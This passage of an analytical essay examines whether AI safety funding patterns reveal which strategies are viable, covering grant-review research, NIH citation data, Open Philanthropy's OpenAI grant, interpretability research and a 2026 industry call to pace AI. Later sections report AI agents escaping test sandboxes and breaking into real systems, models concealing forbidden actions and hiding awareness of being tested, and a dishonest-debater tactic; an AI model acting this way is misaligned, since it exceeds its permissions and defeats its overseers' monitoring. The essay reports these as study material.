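The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjustments for factors including the applicant's publications, the subject and the proposal's length. That is about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6). The estimate uses only the 689 scores for applicants from the host university, because the researchers lacked the necessary details about the other applicants. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the drop. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

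Researchers can't assign novelty to proposals at random, and Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that highly novel ideas may be worse on average. Their other main result is firmer because it rests on random assignment. Reviewers whose work was closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest from it, apparently because experts notice more flaws. In AI safety, this effect would work against alignment, since grantmakers with a machine learning background should be harshest on machine learning proposals.

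The experiment therefore only partly supports the idea that reviewers favour alignment. It is more relevant to augmentation than to halting, because gene editing in the adult brain would probably fall into the most novel fifth of proposals, while a ban on a dangerous technology is an old idea. We also can't tell from the scores how a funder would treat an idea that is familiar but hard to check. For unfamiliar ideas, low scores can do lasting damage. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research which found that scientists abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects, along with the line of research behind them, so a rejection this year may mean fewer applications later.

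### What a failure reveals

A grantmaker who funds a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, can find out within a year or so whether it exists and whether other researchers use it. Papers take longer, but experts can read them and try to repeat the experiments. A campaign for a treaty may run for a decade, and if governments sign, dozens of other groups and events will have contributed. Reprogenetics would take so long to produce its first adult scientists that the grantmaker might have retired by then.

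A funder also learns little from a campaign's outcome about how well its leaders ran it. Suppose a bill has an 8 per cent chance of passing if a skilled group campaigns for it and a 5 per cent chance if an unskilled one does. If the bill fails, the odds that the group is skilled are multiplied by 0.92/0.95, a fall of about 3 per cent. Suppose also that other laboratories can repeat a skilled research team's main result 80 per cent of the time, and an unskilled team's 20 per cent of the time. A single failure to repeat it divides the odds that the team is skilled by four. The funder would have to see the same group lose more than 40 such bills to learn as much about its skill.

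Campaigners can offer earlier signs of progress, such as meetings with lawmakers or signatures on a statement. These are easy to count, but rewarding them creates the same danger as a bonus for papers. A group whose funding renewal depends on the number of meetings it holds will hold more of them, perhaps with the lawmakers who have the least influence.

Even a modest bias towards checkable work could have a large effect on budgets. Suppose grantmakers value halt campaigns at half their true worth, only because they can't check the results. With logarithmic returns, the campaigns would get half as much money, relative to alignment, as they should. With the flatter curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's charities, where η is 0.375, they would get about a sixth as much (a factor of 2^(1/0.375)). Without the bias, alignment's funding lead of up to 35 to 1 in 2025 would shrink to about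 17 to 1 in the first case and to between 5 and 6 to 1 in the second, so alignment would still get more money in both. Nobody has measured the bias, and grantmakers may not have one.

### When failure does harm

A failed research project mostly wastes money and the researchers' time, but a failed campaign can leave its cause worse off. An inexperienced lobbyist may put a senator off AI safety for years, a protest that turns hostile or violent may discredit groups that had nothing to do with it, and a badly drafted law may be hard to repeal.

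A funder who takes possible harm into account may sensibly choose the strategy that is less likely to succeed. Suppose a research project has a 10 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 10 on average. A campaign has a 15 per cent chance of doing the same amount of good and a 10 per cent chance of doing 80 units of harm, so it is worth 15 − 8 = 7. The funder should therefore back the research. Open Philanthropy may have reasoned similarly when it told the Center for AI Policy that it set an especially high bar for lobbying groups.

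Research can do harm too. If Dai or Wentworth is right, some successful alignment research has made the overall situation worse, and a benchmark that measures danger also gives developers a target to train towards. But this harm spreads through many products over several years, and hardly anyone traces it back to a grant, whereas an embarrassing protest is in the news the next morning. Grantmakers may overestimate the difference in risk between research and advocacy because they are much more likely to be blamed when advocacy goes wrong.

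American law also makes lobbying harder to fund. Charities that can offer donors a tax deduction may do only limited lobbying. Under a formula they can opt into, they may spend on lobbying 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of their annual budget and a falling share of the rest, with a cap of $1 million a year. A charity that spends $5.6 million, as MIRI expected to in 2024, could spend about $430,000 of that on lobbying. Private foundations, through which many rich families give, face a heavy tax if they earmark grants for lobbying, though they can give general support to a charity that does some. Groups in another legal category may lobby without limit, but their donors get no deduction.

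The part of the funding gap caused by these rules isn't evidence about whether the halt strategy is viable, but the rules can't explain most of the gap. Protests, advertisements about the danger of superintelligence and research on how to verify a treaty count as lobbying only if they press for particular legislation, and a billionaire can afford to fund lobbying without the tax deduction.

### The year of benchmarks

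In October 2024 Thomas Barnes spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's public grants for work on AI risk. He found $28 million in technical grants for the year so far, and classed 68 per cent of the money as evaluations and benchmarks (*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, 2024). Other technical funding had dropped from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and he projected $10.8 million for 2024, 83 per cent less than in 2022. He worried that the world would understand very well how dangerous systems emerge but have no way to prevent them.

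This is weaker evidence of a preference for work that is easy to evaluate than it looks. Barnes sorted most of the grants by name alone and expected to have made errors. Most of the evaluation money came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks, so the 68 per cent largely reflects one decision about what to ask for. The staff may have made that decision because governments needed better tests before they could regulate anything, a reason unrelated to how easily a funder can check the results.

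The public list was also very incomplete. The $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for 2024 is six times the total Barnes found. If none of the missing money went to evaluations, his roughly $19 million of evaluation grants would be only 11 per cent of that. The categories don't match exactly, and some of the missing grants probably funded evaluations, so the true share is probably between 11 and 68 per cent.

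The shortage of grantmakers probably explains part of the preference for work that is easy to evaluate. A small team can write one set of criteria for a call for benchmarks and apply it to many applications, but an unusual theoretical project needs someone who can spend weeks working out whether it makes sense. If the shortage does contribute, the preference should weaken when a foundation hires more staff or finds another way to choose projects.

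### Two large grants for theory

By 2026 the same foundation was making grants that didn't fit the pattern well. Its $160 million for Resolution is almost as much as the $168 million it reports for all of 2024. Pirate Wires (2026) reported the grant in July, a month after Resolution was founded, so the organisation had almost no output of its own to assess. Much of its work will be theoretical, and its founders accept that all of their lines of research could fail.

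Coefficient's $10 million for Tsimerman's institute is a still clearer exception, because neither his background nor the institute's plans gave grantmakers a score to look up. The foundation approved the money 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026, but he had until recently worked in number theory, according to the Harvard Society of Fellows' *Former Junior Fellow Jacob Tsimerman Awarded Fields Medal* (2026). Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI developers. Tsimerman is on leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

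Other funders support theory too. Britain's Alignment Project has announced its first 60 grants, according to UK AISI. OpenAI, which contributes to the fund, says the project covers subjects including computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. It says it supports the fund partly because "uncorrelated" research is needed outside the companies.

A strict version of the bias claim, that funders pay only for results they can measure, is therefore false. But in the two Coefficient grants, reputation may have stood in for measurable results. Irving had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and had led teams at two AI companies. A small programme at FAR.AI, the technical research lab, openly uses reputation this way. *FAR.AI Grant Program* explains that, because of "limited evaluation capacity", the programme considers only researchers nominated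 by experts with a strong track record. Open Philanthropy gave the programme $12 million to distribute.

Reputation is reasonable evidence in both of Coefficient's cases. Irving earned his in alignment. Tsimerman earned his in another field, but the institute exists to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety, and a Fields medallist is well placed to do that. But reputation is evidence about the researcher, and even a brilliant researcher can spend a career on a problem that has no solution.

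Theory is also easier to check than it first appears. Other mathematicians can verify a proof, and increasingly a computer can, but neither can verify whether its assumptions will hold for a real superintelligence. A halt campaign offers a funder neither correct proofs nor a Fields Medal. The nearest equivalent to a Fields Medallist might be a diplomat who had negotiated an arms treaty. If such a person asked for $10 million to work towards a halt and Coefficient took two years to refuse, reputation would not easily explain the difference in treatment. No such case is on record, so the two grants mainly show that funders can be flexible about evidence within technical research.

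Coefficient has also changed its procedures in ways that could help unusual proposals. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so a grantmaker who understands a strange idea no longer has to explain it to a long chain of colleagues who might prefer something easier to defend. The foundation has hired Caleb Watney to lead its work on AI policy in Washington, which may make it better at judging political projects.

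### The case for preferring work that can be checked

Some preference for checkable work makes sense because a funder can stop paying for it once it is clear that it will fail. Suppose two projects each have a 20 per cent chance of success and cost $10 million a year for five years. A test at the end of the first year shows whether one of them will succeed, while the other gives no sign until the end. The project with the test costs $18 million on average, because the funder spends $10 million on the first year and has a 20 per cent chance of spending another $40 million. The other always costs $50 million. With $180 million, a funder could start ten projects with such a test and expect two successes, but could complete only three without one and expect 0.6 successes.

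An unbiased funder would thus strongly prefer the project with the test, though both are equally viable.

An early failure in research on debate between AI systems revealed a weakness in the method. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, tested debate with people in place of the AI systems. Two people argued about a physics problem in front of a judge who hadn't seen it, and one of them defended a wrong answer. Barnes found several ways for the dishonest side to win and changed the rules to block them. But she couldn't block one strategy, in which the dishonest debater gave an argument so long and complicated that neither side could locate the mistake, then challenged the honest debater to point it out. Irving says the problem still has no good solution.

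A funder can learn about a serious flaw in debate before anyone relies on it to control a superintelligence. A treaty might contain an equally serious flaw that nobody discovers until a government exploits it. If alignment research has kept its funding through years when experiments could have exposed its weaknesses, that counts somewhat in its favour.

Being easy to evaluate counts for less if the experiments can't test the cases that matter. Irving says today's models lose track of a debate after a few exchanges, which a superintelligence would not do, so experiments with them may miss the hardest problems. He also recalls a DeepMind model called Sparrow, which had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The earlier tests had accurately measured the behaviour they covered, but they didn't show what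 the model would do in a new setting.

Irving's opinions show how little we can learn about a person from the size of their grant. He leads Resolution, but when 80,000 Hours asked him when AI development should slow down, he answered "Now". He thought it would be hard for one company to slow down alone, but that fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown if they all agreed.

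## Checking the inference against past allocations

Any of these biases could be real but too weak to matter much. One way to find out is to check whether the work that funding favoured in the past later did better. Few funded AI safety projects have results that can be counted, but more than a hundred thousand funded medical research projects do.

### Grant scores in medicine

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, sends each application to a panel of scientists in the field. NIH converts the panel's scores to a percentile, where 0 is the best, and generally funds applications in that order until the money runs out. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of 137,215 standard research grants that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers each grant produced within five years, the citations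 those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that drew on the work.

Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year. They also adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers, grants, degrees, experience and university, because a panel could seem good at judging ideas when it was only rewarding famous applicants. After these adjustments, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) went with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer papers and 14 per cent fewer patents. Without any adjustments, the gap in citations was 19 per cent, so the adjustments removed only about a fifth of it. The panels did best with exceptional work, where the same difference in score went with 22 per cent fewer papers among the most cited 0.1 per cent.

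Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much gloomier conclusion from the same data. They analysed only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, since NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. A grant picked at random from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, 17 per cent earned no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH might as well choose the best 20 per cent of applications and draw lots among them.

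Both results can be true because citations vary so much. The average grant in Li and Agha's data earned 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Fang and colleagues report an r² of 0.0078, or a correlation of about 0.09. A score one standard deviation worse should therefore lower a grant's expected citations by about 0.09 × 574, or roughly 50, which is 17 per cent of the average. That is close to what Li and Agha found, even though the score is almost useless for predicting how any particular grant will do. Such scores are therefore very useful to an agency with thousands of grants, but of little use to someone judging whether one project will work or comparing only three, such as alignment, halting and augmentation.

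Grants with a percentile of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, but Fang and colleagues found no such difference from 3 upwards. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) suggests that panels can recognise the top 2 per cent and the weak proposals but can't rank those in between. If AI safety funders are similar, they can recognise a hopeless project, but their rejection of a merely unfashionable one is weak evidence that it isn't viable.

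Fang and colleagues also calculated what would happen if NIH could fund only half of the grants they studied and chose by score. A grant in the more cited half would have a 58 per cent chance of being chosen, compared with 42 per cent for one in the less cited half. Learning that NIH had chosen a grant would therefore multiply the odds that it was in the more cited half by 58/42, or about 1.4. The same ratio would raise the earlier estimate of the chance that a strategy is viable from 30 per cent to 37 per cent.

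*Supporting grant reviewers through the scientometric ranking of applicants* (2023) also reports that, across 13,303 grant applications, reviewers' scores barely correlated with later publications, while applicants' past records predicted those publications much better. The literature review quoted in *Registered report protocol* (2025) calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

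Medical grants test the inference under favorable conditions. The panels followed a fixed procedure and compared proposals within one specialism, so they did not have to choose between options as different as laboratory research and lobbying. The results could also be counted within a few years. However, both NIH studies covered only funded grants. Reviewers may be much better at rejecting bad proposals than at ranking good ones, and a study that leaves out the rejected proposals would miss most of that skill.

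### A record of AI safety's past

Nobody has anything like the NIH data for AI safety. The nearest equivalent is a genealogy of the field, compiled in July 2026, which lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including grants, important papers and the founding of organisations. The compiler linked these events to 129 actors and 18 directions of work. The compiler also searched a preprint server for papers on 23 directions, some of them subdivisions of others, and concluded that money and research seldom arrived at the same time.

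The dataset's event counts depend on how thoroughly the compiler searched each period. The compiler covered 2024 and 2025 in far more detail than earlier years, so an apparent burst of activity in those two years may partly reflect the closer search. The paper counts depend on the search terms. When the compiler dropped the bare word "interpretability" from one search because it was picking up much of general machine learning, the count for that direction fell severalfold.

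The funding figures have the most serious gaps. They cover 79 itemised grants totalling $764 million, each a stated sum for a stated purpose. Some are announced government budgets that may not have been fully spent. The total excludes company salaries and venture investments, and much general support isn't assigned to a particular direction. Over the whole period, the dataset includes only $177 million of itemised grants from Open Philanthropy and its successor Coefficient Giving, about half of the $351 million that the foundation reports committing in 2025 alone. A direction with a small figure may therefore have received money that the dataset doesn't attribute to it.

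Even a perfect check against past allocations could not show which strategies worked, because nobody knows how to count averted catastrophes. It can help with a narrower comparison of what funders paid for, what they hoped would happen, and what actually happened.

### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit that worked mostly on advancing AI. According to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), a critical blog post, this was more than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. The genealogy puts the foundation's spending on technical safety at $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, and this grant accounts for about 70 per cent of the 2017 figure.

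Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that the case for the grant behind that jump depended on a partnership with OpenAI, so the jump did not show a surge of confidence in alignment research. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join the company's board, visit about once a week and, with one other board member, oversee its work on safety and governance. The foundation was "willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact". It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on risk.

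Unusually, the foundation published the questions it would use to judge the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI groups, and whether the two organisations' leaders agreed about the main risks.

The foundation was right early on about OpenAI's importance. The effect of the partnership is harder to establish. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled a member of the foundation's staff saying that it had led to good changes, which confidentiality agreements prevented her from describing. The leaders did not stay in agreement. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped to found Anthropic, a direct competitor. Helen Toner, who had once worked for the foundation, joined the board that year. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.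 He returned within days, and Toner then left the board.

Some critics believe the money did harm by speeding up OpenAI, and with it the whole industry. In the same discussion, a commenter who had reread messages from 2016 and spoken with Karnofsky replied that OpenAI would certainly have started without it. The commenter thought that OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising. Another commenter objected that research depends partly on luck, so more money buys more attempts at a breakthrough. Neither side could show what OpenAI would have done with $30 million less.

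The grant was an excellent forecast of which organisation would matter but, on the public evidence, a poor forecast of how much a board seat could do. An observer in 2017 saw only the size of the grant and could not have told how much of it rested on each prediction. The foundation also had close ties to the organisation it was judging. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

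### Three lines of technical research

Agent foundations, interpretability and training with human feedback have fared very differently. The genealogy's paper counts cover the last two well enough to compare them with the whole field.

| Papers found per year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and related training methods | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |
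| Interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| AI safety as a whole, each paper counted once | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |

The separate searches overlap, and many papers on human feedback never mention safety, so the upper rows are not parts of the bottom one.

In 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. They hoped this would let a system learn goals that nobody could write down as a formula. The genealogy lists no itemised grants for such work, although general support for OpenAI, where Christiano worked, may have paid for a little of it. Companies later made the method a standard part of training chatbots, and the number of papers on it and its successors grew about 70-fold between 2021 and 2025. Grants would therefore not have predicted which safety technique spread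 furthest.

Whether the method succeeded depends on whether one expected it to improve chatbots or to make superintelligence safe. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. The method clearly helped make existing products behave well. But the alignment strategy is meant for systems that people can no longer easily supervise, and the method has not yet faced its main test on those.

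Interpretability also grew without much grant money. The genealogy records only $1.04 million in grants for it. The compiler calculated that interpretability produced about 37 times as many papers as it would have at the average number of papers per dollar. That ratio is so high mainly because the recorded grants are so small. In the table, interpretability papers grew about 9.5-fold from 2021 to 2025, slightly less than the 11-fold growth of AI safety as a whole. AI companies were also paying their own teams, and investors put $50 million into a single interpretability start-up, Goodfire, in one funding round.

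Early interpretability researchers hoped to understand each piece of a neural network, an aim associated especially with Chris Olah, now at Anthropic. They have not managed this for a leading model, but they have found other uses for interpretability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. One copy of the model describes a pattern of activity in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the pattern from that description. The researchers train both together to make the rebuilt pattern match the original, so the description has to carry information about it. When Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Reading what a model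 hasn't said would be useful to any alignment strategy, though an informative description can still leave out what matters most.

Agent foundations fits the inference better, because Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, backed it much less than it backed OpenAI, and the work faded. Agent foundations is the attempt to work out mathematically how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, before anybody builds one. MIRI made it its main subject in 2013. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what the foundation had given OpenAI in spring 2017. The genealogy has almost no events in agent foundations after 2021 apart from MIRI's change of direction in 2024.

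MIRI kept spending more than $5 million a year until it changed strategy, so lack of money is not the best explanation for the decline of its technical research, although a funder can cause a decline by predicting one and withholding money. MIRI changed strategy because it had come to think that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time. That conclusion was as much about the time available as about the mathematics, so it left open what the research might achieve over several decades.

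Theory has since attracted money again, above all at Resolution, which plans to use AI systems for much of the work. Resolution studies different subjects from MIRI, but anyone who concluded around 2021 that funders had lost interest in theory because it couldn't work would have had to reconsider five years later, when the tools had changed.

These cases are too few for a proper test, and they were chosen partly in hindsight. People are more likely to remember a poorly funded method that became standard across the industry than one that failed. A fair test would require picking a date, listing every approach under discussion at the time, defining success for each in advance, and comparing the results with each approach's funding on that date. Open Philanthropy wrote down expectations in 2017 that would allow such a comparison, but few other funders have done so.

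### Support for a slowdown in 2026

The most recent test is the halt strategy, and it is still under way. Its campaigners had about $10 million a year and some 35 people in the 2025 headcount, a tiny share of the field's resources. Someone judging the strategy by that share would have expected the idea of slowing AI down to stay on the fringe, especially inside the companies.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement asking the US for a way to pace AI. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171. The signatories include Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Wojciech Zaremba, who is responsible for the OpenAI Foundation's safety grants. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of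 Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and legal ways to control how fast companies automate AI research. They did not ask for a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei went further, proposing that governments should be able to block risky training and that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. No government has stopped the development of more capable AI, and a 90-day wait is much weaker than a ban that lasts until somebody can prove the models safe.

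These events are therefore evidence about traction more than viability. Da Rui and Fournes's conditions for a pause include agreement among experts that pausing is the responsible choice, and the industry has moved some way towards this. They also include a technical and legal framework that is ready to use, but the signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools for deliberately pacing AI, so by their own account this condition remains unmet. The signatories also gave up little by signing. A slowdown that binds every company hurts each of them far less than stopping alone, and the signatories complain in the statement of the pressure on each company not to slow down unilaterally.

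Still, low funding poorly predicted how much support the idea could win. The expectation that the companies would change little was roughly accurate for three years, but within three months it became badly wrong.

A security incident at OpenAI, rather than campaigning, probably deserves much of the credit for the employees' statement. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that earlier in July, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI had escaped their sandboxes and broken into Hugging Face. A caption in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes the statement as coming "after extensive OpenAI security incident". The timing suggests that the breach prompted the statement, but signatures on this scale take time to collect, so the organisers may have started before it.

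Several other incidents became public too late to have prompted the statement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that on 30 July the company disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) dates the British AI Security Institute's report of unsanctioned actions by another Claude model to 4 August. Employees may have heard of some of these incidents before they became public, and all of the incidents could have influenced the executives in September.

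The signatories' own comments mostly concern the speed of progress and the competition between companies. Matthew Rahtz, who had worked on capability tests at Google for three years, wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". Leo Gao of OpenAI described a race that nobody is willing to leave unilaterally. None of the most prominently displayed comments credits a campaign group. But people seldom know where they first came across an idea, and engineers at an AI company might hesitate to cite protesters outside their office. By 2026 campaigners had spent years making it respectable to propose a slowdown.

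A rough way to divide the credit is to compare two probabilities. Suppose a statement like this had a probability p₀ of appearing in 2026 without any campaigns and a higher probability p₁ with them. If the campaigns never put anyone off, the chance that they were necessary for it is

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁.

That chance is 20 per cent if they raised the probability from 40 to 50 per cent, and 80 per cent if they raised it from 10 to 50. The timing and the comments both suggest something nearer the first case. A more precise estimate would need evidence that nobody has published, such as a survey of signatories about what changed their minds and when, or a comparison of companies whose staff had different amounts of contact with campaigners.

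Some of the credit may belong to technical research. Dawn Song of Meta explained her signature by citing CyberGym and ExploitGym, tests on which AI agents had found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. A count of grants would classify such tests as technical safety, but Song used them as a reason to slow down. Funding for one strategy can therefore help another gain traction.

If fast progress and frightening incidents caused most of the support, the episode is only modest evidence that halt campaigns are a good use of resources, since the support might have come without the campaigns. It is still evidence against the belief that company insiders could never support a slowdown, and some of the pessimism about halting depended on that belief.

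### When people change course

A funding total builds up over years for many reasons, some of them long out of date. A shift in where funding goes is often more informative, because much of what distorts the total stays the same before and after the shift.

Suppose a funder overrates alignment relative to halting by a constant factor b, perhaps because its results are easier to check. Let v₁ and v₂ be the true values of v for the two strategies in the earlier budget formula. With logarithmic returns, the funder's spending on the two will have the ratio

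x₁/x₂ = b × v₁/v₂.

An outsider who doesn't know b cannot work out v₁/v₂ from this. But if the ratio later falls from 40 to 10 and b has not changed, the funder must now think that v₁/v₂ is a quarter of what it was, whatever b is. With the flatter curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's charities, the same fall would mean that the funder's estimate of v₁/v₂ had dropped only to about 60 per cent of its old value. A fall in the ratio therefore shows that the funder has lowered its estimate, but an outsider needs to know the curve to tell by how much.

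The argument fails when the bias has changed. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost support during a fight over chips and product launches, so the loss was poor evidence about its research. Good Ventures withdrew from several areas in 2023 and 2024 partly for reasons unrelated to the merit of the work, so observers who took each withdrawal as a judgment on it would often have been wrong. Stated reasons help outsiders tell such cases from a change of mind about the work.

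In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team explained fairly fully why it was turning towards safety work that would produce results sooner. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's long-term aim had been to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact.

Some of the reasons concern feasibility. Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but turning internal activity into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. These results should lower an outsider's confidence that full explanation will succeed soon and raise it for the more modest approach. Lindsey's team does not consider the new tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

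Another reason for the shift is that quick results have become more valuable. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their written reasoning will miss more. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. Anthropic also has to investigate why its models have attacked real systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. None of this is evidence that the old aim was impossible.

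Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues wrote that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could attack directly, regularly testing whether they were making progress. They also wrote, in a passage Henry quotes, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours".

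Two teams at rival companies dropped much the same ambition. This is stronger evidence than one team's decision but weaker than two independent decisions, because the teams read each other's work and Anthropic's team decided second. Still, Lindsey's emphasis on hidden reasoning and recent incidents suggests that the Anthropic team had its own reasons.

Such changes are most informative to outsiders when they require a sacrifice. A team that has built its reputation on a method has every reason to keep praising it, so its decision to scale the method back deserves more weight than a rival's criticism. MIRI sacrificed more, because agent foundations had been its main subject for about a decade when it gave up most of its technical research and began to warn against building the systems at all. Few organisations have moved so completely between alignment and halting, and none had more to lose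 by admitting that its own research would probably be too late.

Departures of this kind are rare, and it would be easy to count only those in one direction. While MIRI was leaving technical research, several hundred people were entering it, some of whom gave up better-paid work. The best comparison is between people who made similar sacrifices to move in opposite directions after seeing similar evidence.

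Resolution could eventually supply a much larger example. If its founders returned part of their $160 million after two years, explained which obstacles had stopped them, and called for a halt instead, outsiders would learn much more from that than from the original grant.
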